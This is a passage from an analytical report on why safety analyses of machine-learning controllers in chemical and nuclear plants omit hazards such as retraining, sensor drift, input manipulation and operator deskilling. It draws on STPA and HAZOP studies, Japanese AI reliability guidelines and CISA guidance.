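The Korean team therefore improved the coverage of training data but dropped the entries closest to retraining. The ferry report's entry on change management lists failure to analyse the effects of a change as one possible cause, which would apply directly to a network that was retrained but not re-examined. The Korean version refers only to configuration management.

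The ferry report's entries on software updates come under "on board maintenance programs", a heading the Korean team may have thought irrelevant to a reactor. The team may also have covered updates in the part of its analysis it did not publish.

This comparison supports the claim that analysts using STPA include different hazards, even when they start from the same list. It does not show that personal judgement caused every difference. A team planning a driverless ferry, for example, may have had less reason to consider a switch to manual operation.

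#### The Korean hazard and the handbook's rules

The Korean team also kept the ferry report's name for the hazard, although STPA treats a software failure as a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. The entry passes some of the handbook's other tests, since the designers can influence such a failure and want to prevent it, and the list of five hazards is short enough.

Leveson and Thomas warn that putting component-level causes in the list of hazards restricts the analysis and makes less obvious causes easy to overlook. They add that professionals used to other methods sometimes make this mistake.

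In the Korean paper, the mistake affects which losses the analysis covers. The team links excessive reactor temperature to all four of its losses, including injury to people and contamination of the environment. It links AI software failure, the one hazard it examined in depth, only to equipment damage and lost electricity generation. But the neural network helps control temperature and pressure during part of the start-up, so a bad decision by the network could presumably contribute to overheating. If the team had treated software failure as a cause of overheating, the entries for software failure would also have been linked to injury.

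The team had access to the handbook. Its paper cites the handbook and repeats several of the handbook's sentences almost exactly in the introduction. The team may have read only the opening chapters, or found a finished table easier to follow than a list of rules.

### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, comes closer to separating the analysts' influence from the system's. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, made one site visit and could put questions to the staff.

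Six of the teams estimated how often particular accidents would happen. At first, their estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000. The coordinators then gave them common assumptions, such as the length of pipe to analyse and the number of deliveries per year, and the teams recalculated. This table divides the highest estimate for each accident by the lowest:

| Accident | With each team's own assumptions | With common assumptions |
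|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe for refrigerated ammonia breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The truck-unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, much of the initial disagreement came from differences in what the teams included. Some analysed only 10 metres of it and others as much as 900 metres. Some assumed it was in use all year, and one assumed only 20 hours. When all the teams used 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, their estimates nearly agreed. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such differences to ambiguous descriptions of the accidents and limited contact with the plant's staff, so the teams disagreed partly because they lacked shared information, not only because their judgement differed.

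Common assumptions did not help with the truck-unloading arm. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data covered only a broken arm, so the team had to guess the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the spread among the estimates would fall from a factor of 14,000 to a factor of 40.

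Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may be right. But an analyst who counts only causes with published failure rates will tend to leave out new causes. For example, a plant that installs a learned controller is unlikely to find a published rate for bad retraining.

The report states that shared assumptions reduced the differences between the teams' estimates to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the unloading arm. But its table shows that the disagreement about the burst truck tank grew, because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold.

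#### Did the teams omit different hazards?

Lauridsen and colleagues found that every team identified the most important hazardous events, although the accident scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail. Large differences in the teams' frequency estimates therefore do not mean that they overlooked different hazards. This finding counts against the idea that major omissions depend mainly on who does the analysis.

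Even when teams named the same hazard, they could define it differently. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall held most of it, and one considered damage to 40% of the roof. The calculated distance to a concentration that would kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Two analyses that name sensor drift could differ just as much if one team means a small error in one sensor and the other means large errors in several.

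The seven teams also used different methods, and in one case the method seems to have affected the ranking more than the analysts did. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, the six teams that estimated frequencies agreed that a burst truck tank was the least likely of the common accidents. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required. It ranked the burst tank among the most likely because one or two failures could cause it, however rare those failures were.

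The project excluded a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. A team that followed this brief would have had little reason to examine operators' loss of skill, whatever its interests. In that case, the people who defined the project, not the analysts, would have caused the omission.

### Experiments with methods and people

Controlled experiments can test a method's effect by assigning people to groups at random. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis and with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance.

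In an experiment with novice students, STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements than the two older methods but took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. The difference in requirements suggests that the choice of method affects results even when the analysts have similar backgrounds. The experiment does not show which of the five hazards a professional team would find, because it counted software requirements for systems with no learned controller.

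Comparing analyses by the number of scenarios they list can also be misleading. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant and found that the number of loss scenarios depended greatly on how willing the analyst was to combine similar causes. One analyst might write three entries for a frozen, a noisy and a drifting level sensor, while another might write a single entry for "wrong level reading". The first list is longer, but both analysts may have considered the same faults.

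Comparing an analysis with a fixed list avoids this problem. The plant's existing analysis listed 40 failure modes for 27 components, and Koivisto could identify all 40 with STPA. McCormack and Read, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, also used a benchmark, to compare four methods on a hypothetical manual task. STPA identified the largest share of the benchmark's risks, but only one analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect a better analyst.

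*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* gives more direct evidence about individuals. It tested Net-HARMS, a method for finding risks across a whole work system, by comparing participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals performed poorly, but pooling their results made them significantly more valid. Pooling can help only if people's results differ, so this supports the claim that analysts using the same method find different risks. However, the expert analysis may also have missed risks, and pooling cannot add risks that no participant found.

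### What shapes the choice

Several factors can determine which hazards an analyst includes, and some are outside the analyst's control, so differences between analysts are not always free choices.

A hazard that is missing from the piping diagram may still enter the analysis because someone on the team knows about it. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that Trevor Kletz, one of the method's early users, warned about attempts to automate it because a team member may know of a serious condition that nobody could read from the diagram. For a learned controller, that person might be a data engineer who remembers deleting the start-up records. A team without such a person could follow the method correctly and still miss the problem.

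Pasman and Rogers note that HAZOP sessions are tiring, that productivity falls in the afternoon, and that the recommended practice is to meet for only half a day. A team that leaves retraining until the end of a long session may give it little thought.

A plant that buys a finished controller from a vendor may not receive the training records or the simulator. Its analysts can write "faults in training data" in a table, but they cannot check whether the records include enough start-ups. They could still record the missing information as an open question, so that a later reader would know why the analysis stops there.

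Valdez Banda and Kannos analysed the ferries before anyone had planned their detailed design, and the Korean software was still in development when it was analysed. At that stage nobody can measure how far a particular sensor drifts or how often an operator practises. But the ferry analysts included faulty software updates, so an early start does not fully excuse leaving out later changes.

Koivisto considered only one loss, the melting of fuel in the storage pool, because the plant's risk model at that level covers only fuel damage. This limit was sensible for his comparison, but a general study of the cooling system that started from it would miss any hazard that could injure a worker without melting fuel.

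Page limits may explain gaps in the literature, but not gaps in a plant's own files. The ferry report has more than 60 pages, while the Korean paper has about three. Koivisto also prints only selected examples.

Reusing an earlier table saves time and can preserve good ideas from another industry. It can also pass on gaps in the original, or a mistake, as happened with "AI software failure". The Korean team made changes, so copying does not rule out judgement. But an analyst who starts from a full table may find it easier to delete an entry than to think of a new one.

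### When nearly everyone makes the same choice

Individual choice explains differences between analyses better than it explains an omission that most of them share. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, only two of 31 STPA analyses modelled development. The analysts' interests might explain why those two did so, but not why the other 29 all stopped at the system in operation, unless something led those analysts to similar choices.

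The handbook's examples may be one influence on analysts' choices. Leveson and Thomas explain how to identify hazards with eight examples, including aircraft that fly too close together, a satellite that cannot collect data and a nuclear plant that releases dangerous materials. All eight concern a system in operation. A beginner who imitates them will probably start with the running plant, even though the text allows a wider boundary.

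The Korean paper is mixed evidence for this explanation. The team adopted a hazard that the handbook advises against, which shows that an example can influence analysts more than a written rule. But the example came from a ferry report, not the handbook, so analysts may follow whichever worked example most resembles their own project. Testing this for the 31 papers would require comparing their tables with the sources they cite, as with the Korean table and the ferry report.

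The difference affects how much a plant can improve its analysis by adding analysts. Suppose five analysts work separately, and each has a 50% chance of including the training-data pipeline. The chance that at least one of them includes it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If each has only a 2-in-31 chance, as the survey might suggest, the figure falls to about 28%. If all five work only from the same table, adding analysts will not help.

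Pooling several analyses therefore works well when people overlook different things, but when they share a default, the plant needs to change it, for example by starting from a table that already has rows for retraining and operators' practice. PHASE similarly gives analysts a list of possible boundaries for AI systems. Four graduate students tried an early draft of PHASE, and their comments were used to make it clearer, but their results were not compared with those of people using the ordinary handbook.

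## Hazards left to other reviews

Plants divide safety work among specialists, so a hazard analysis may omit a hazard because somebody else is supposed to examine it. Security staff assess attacks, a change review covers modifications, and human-factors specialists study what operators can realistically do. A HAZOP team that records nothing about falsified readings may have left them to people who understand networks better.

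Specialists study some of the five hazards separately, as Yockey and Idaho National Laboratory did with attacks on learned reactor control. But dividing the work protects a plant only if the other review covers the hazard and its findings reach everyone who relies on them. If a security team discovers that one intruder could alter both the tower's level reading and its high-level alarm, but nobody tells the HAZOP team, the HAZOP record will still list the alarm as an independent safeguard.

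A paper that intentionally leaves a hazard to another review should also say so. If Kwon and colleagues had written that a security review would deal with false readings, their grade for input manipulation would be "excluded". Their grade is "absent", as is that of Mascherona and colleagues, so a reader cannot tell whether the two teams left the hazard to another review or never thought of it.

### What Japan's guidelines hand over

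*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) leaves hazards to other reviews much more explicitly. It comes from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, made up of the industry ministry, labour ministry and fire agency, and is for refineries and chemical plants. The second edition came out in March 2021, four months after the first, and appears to be the current one.

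The guidelines are mostly voluntary. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency announced the second edition to local fire authorities in a 2021 notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について*, which describes itself as advice. Companies that use AI for statutory inspections of high-pressure gas equipment have a firmer duty, because a separate government notification tells them to consider safety using documents such as these.

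The Liaison Council's guidelines address only the risk of misjudgment by the machine-learning component, such as a policy choosing a bad valve position. They exclude hardware failures, all other software, the work of the people responsible for plant safety, and cyber security. If installing the component leads to changes in equipment, systems or procedures, the plant must carry out change management, but the guidelines do not cover how to do it. The council warns that following the guidelines cannot by itself make the whole plant safe.

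Within these limits the guidelines are thorough, especially on training data. The checklist has questions on whether the team has considered how to handle start-up data, whether the data include disturbances such as weather, and whether anyone has fully examined the simulator's validity. Plant engineers have to confirm that the data cover the plant's operating conditions. A team that answered these questions honestly would probably notice if its archive contained no start-ups.

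The guidelines also have the team plan retraining in advance, including how often to update the model, or what would trigger an update, and how to test the new version. The team considers whether the assumptions made during development suit the data gathered in operation. After an update, it returns to the testing phase.

The guidelines suggest separate controller targets for steady running and for unsteady operation, which includes start-up. Separate targets could reveal that an update improves steady running but worsens unsteady operation. However, the suggested target for unsteady operation is a quicker transition to steady running, and a new version could meet it while letting the level swing further during the transition.

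The council explains in its questions and answers that it left out cyberattacks because they are not specific to machine learning. This is only partly right, because although false readings can mislead any controller, neural networks can also be vulnerable to tiny, calculated changes like those that Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested. Someone designing a security assessment for conventional control systems would have no reason to test for this weakness.

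### How the guidelines use a HAZOP

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists a clearer account of the relation to HAZOP and FMEA as the first change in the second edition. The account depends on safety integrity levels (SILs), a scale from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. At SIL 1, a function that the plant rarely needs may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is called on. The Liaison Council does not allow a machine-learning component to carry SIL 2 or higher.

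A team first decides whether the plant needs a new SIL assessment. It can do without one if an existing HAZOP has confirmed the plant's safety, for example by finding that the machine-learning system neither starts nor spreads any dangerous scenario. The team then looks up a required level in a table, which this simplified version condenses:

| Worst result of a misjudgment | The component acts directly | A person confirms its decision | It only informs a person |
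|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or 10 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher number brings stricter requirements for the data and the model. At 0.1, the team must record the main things that could degrade the component's quality. At 0.2, it must also analyse the risks to the whole system, using existing fault tree or STPA results if there are any and doing a new analysis if not. A strict performance target can also bring in this requirement. A team may therefore not have to do a system-wide analysis if an operator judges the AI's advice.

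This relies heavily on the operator's judgement, although the guidelines exclude operators' work from their scope. During operation, quality staff check the system and its machine-learning component at set times. Operators take part as reviewers, but no check tests whether they can still recognise bad advice. If they gradually lose that ability, the level in the last column becomes too low, and no step in the procedure would prompt anyone to raise it.

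The butadiene controller shows how quickly a plant's column in the table can change. In 2021 the guidelines described it as a reference system whose suggested values people could accept or reject. Their "optimization of operation" use case puts such a component in the last column. In January 2022 the controller began moving the valves itself, which corresponds to the first column. If a misjudgment could cause at most a few million yen of damage, this change would raise the requirement from 0.1 to a full SIL assessment.

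The council advises teams to consider early how the level would rise if they later removed the human check. A company that had followed this advice would have known before the trial that its first assessment would not be enough.

A HAZOP team may leave the learned controller's training and updates to AI specialists. Those specialists may then treat the HAZOP as evidence that the controller cannot cause an accident, and choose a less demanding assessment. In that case, because each group relies on the other, neither asks what happens if the archived training data include no start-ups.

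Two rules in the guidelines reduce this danger. A team may not use HAZOP results that it cannot properly justify, and a severe enough result in the table reinstates the SIL assessment. A careful HAZOP would also prevent the shortcut, since the illustrative row for the tower lists the learned controller as a cause of flooding. But the guidelines' 14 steps, which run from defining the system's purpose to updating it, do not include revising the plant's HAZOP.

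### The seven worked records

The ministries published seven assessment records with the second edition, all based on actual projects. Five deal with inspection, maintenance or early warning. The other two deal with plant operation, one from a project by Yokogawa and JSR and the other from a project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks.

The Liaison Council quotes performance targets from Yokogawa and JSR and from ENEOS and Preferred Networks. Yokogawa and JSR wanted the plant to use less energy than before. ENEOS and Preferred Networks converted production efficiency and energy efficiency into a single sum of money and required the controller to keep it above a set level. A policy that handles start-up badly could still meet either target, because a few poor hours hardly affect a year's energy bill. But safety targets belong in another part of the record, so these quotations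 do not justify a grade for any of the five hazards.

A third quotation, from a record by the engineering company JGC Japan on predicting abnormal conditions, is more useful for sensor drift. The system has to show which measurements led to a warning so that people can find the cause. If one thermometer led to most of the warnings, an operator could compare it with a second instrument.

The Yokogawa and JSR record was published in March 2021, ten months before the controller took over the valves, so it cannot include any experience of direct control, retraining in service or operators who have stopped practising.

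### Advice from the security agencies

Security specialists have recently taken a much broader view. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance states that it imposes no requirements, so plants do not have to follow it.

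The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training to maintain those skills and note that involving people in decisions keeps them in practice for emergencies. They also advise teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses.

The agencies use "drift" in this guidance to mean a model's loss of accuracy, and they do not discuss a transmitter whose own error grows. They advise checking other sensors, which could expose such a transmitter, but they also advise continuously refining models with new plant data, which could make its error harder to see.

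The guidance treats model updates mainly as a benefit. It advises plants to update and validate their models regularly, and to test them in simulation before use. One sentence recommends safe operating limits that would detect a model change affecting safety, but it gives no reason why a well-tested update might be worse.

The table below applies the earlier grades to both documents. Because the documents are advice and not hazard analyses, a grade shows what a plant would find in them, not what any plant has done.

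| Hazard | Liaison Council | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data faults | Analysed | Analysed |
| Retraining | Analysed | Named (mostly as a remedy) |
| Sensor drift | Ungraded (nearest: unsuitable input data) | Absent (nearest: checks with other sensors) |
| Input manipulation | Excluded | Analysed, in general terms |
| Deskilling | Excluded, with the rest of operators' work | Analysed |

Sensor drift has no grade for the Japanese guidelines because "absent" would have to be true of their entire checklist. The guidelines exclude hardware reliability, which presumably includes a worn transmitter, but the model's response to a wrong reading is within their scope. One checklist question is about detecting and removing unsuitable input data. Its examples are outliers and data unlike the training set, and a slowly drifting reading may be neither.

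CISA and its partners also address the return of findings. They state that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that plants should write these into their existing functional safety procedures. They want owners to agree on responsibilities with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any contractor. A plant that did all this would have much of what a division of labour needs to work.

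The example in the guidance, a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is much narrower than the advice. Its risk entry lists only the risk that the plant might replace equipment too early. It omits failures that the system misses, which could be far more serious, and the assessment has no item on model drift, updates or the loss of maintenance skills. The assessment is meant to test a business case, so some brevity is fair. But analysts may copy a short example more readily than they follow 20 pages of principles, as the Korean team did with the ferry report.

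### The nuclear regulator's position

Nuclear plants have a regulator that could decide which review covers each hazard. The reviewers who advised the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2021 found its safety assessment principles strong, but concluded that the supporting guidance needed interpretation before it could be meaningfully applied to machine learning. They recommended basing a regulatory framework for AI on the existing principles and called for guidance on data.

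Their report deals with human factors, security and data management under separate headings, much as a plant would divide them among departments. It was advice to ONR five years ago, so it does not establish what ONR requires today, still less what regulators in other countries require.

Settled standards are also lacking outside nuclear power. CISA and its partners say that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office and business computing, not plant control. The Liaison Council relates its procedure to IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, but cautions that following the guidelines does not amount to meeting that standard.

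### Which review owns each hazard

| Hazard | Most likely owner | What the hazard analysts may never hear |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data faults | AI reliability assessment | Nearly all the start-up data came from a simulator |
| Retraining | AI reliability assessment and change review | The new version runs the tower in a different way |
| Sensor drift | Instrument maintenance | How large an error the policy can tolerate |
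| Input manipulation | Security assessment | One intruder could defeat several safeguards |
| Deskilling | None clearly | Operators no longer run the tower by hand |

The division-of-labour explanation fits input manipulation best. Security is an established specialty, the Japanese guidelines expressly leave input manipulation to it, and the 2025 guidance accepts that assignment. The hand-over can still be incomplete. Security staff can restrict network access, but finding which small input errors would together open a valve requires the trained policy and someone able to search it. The AI team has both, but its assessment excludes attacks.

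Where a plant carries out an assessment like the Japanese one, a HAZOP team could reasonably leave the details of training-data faults to it as well. The team would still need the result, because a controller trained on little start-up data is more likely to cause a high level during start-up than during normal running.

Two departments share responsibility for sensor drift. Technicians keep each transmitter within its calibration tolerance, and the AI team tests the policy. The technicians don't know how much error the policy can handle, and the AI team may assume that a calibrated transmitter is accurate enough. Unless one group asks the other, neither will find a harmful combination of small errors.

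Linked models make this worse. The Liaison Council assesses each AI separately, even when one supplies another's input. Suppose a soft sensor estimates the purity of the butadiene, and a learned controller uses the estimate. The soft sensor may pass its assessment with an average error of 0.3 percentage points, and the controller may pass tests that use exact purity values, without anyone having tested the two together.

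This explanation is weakest for deskilling. A human-factors review before the controller starts would rightly find the operators competent, and in later years there may be no modification to prompt a change review and no incident to prompt an investigation. The Japanese guidelines rely on the operators' judgement but don't cover their work. The 2025 guidance describes the hazard well but assigns it to "owners and operators", which at a large company could mean any of several departments.

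A training department could take responsibility for this hazard, and some may already do so without publishing anything. A department owns the hazard only if a named person has to measure manual performance and report any decline to the people who maintain the hazard analysis, so a course on how the AI works would not be enough.

### An update that passes two reviews

The following case uses invented figures for the distillation tower. The learned controller normally keeps the waste-heat valve about 60% open. Under the plant's written procedure for running the tower by hand, operators respond to a rising liquid level by opening that valve by 20 percentage points and waiting for the extra heat to boil off the excess.

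Engineers retrain the policy to save steam. The new version relies more on waste heat and normally keeps the valve 90% open. It holds the level as steadily as the old one and cuts the steam bill.

The policy passes the AI team's reliability assessment because it keeps the level within 5% of the target, stays inside the permitted valve range and saves energy. The team does not look at the manual procedure, since change management is responsible for effects on procedures.

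Next, the engineer fills in the change review form. She truthfully answers no to the questions about new equipment, altered alarm settings and revised procedures, and attaches the AI team's test report. The reviewer sees that specialists have examined the new policy, assumes that they considered how it would affect the operators, and signs.

Some months later, the level starts rising on a cold night, and the operator switches the AI off. He follows the procedure, but the valve can open only 10 more points, so the tower gets half the extra heat the procedure requires. The level keeps rising towards the interlock. The same response would have worked under the old policy.

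Both reviews followed their own rules. More testing of the policy would not have helped, because the policy did exactly what the engineers wanted. The HAZOP still lists "operator can switch the AI off" as a safeguard, although the update weakened it. One extra question on either form could have caught the problem: what state does the new version leave the tower in when somebody switches it off?
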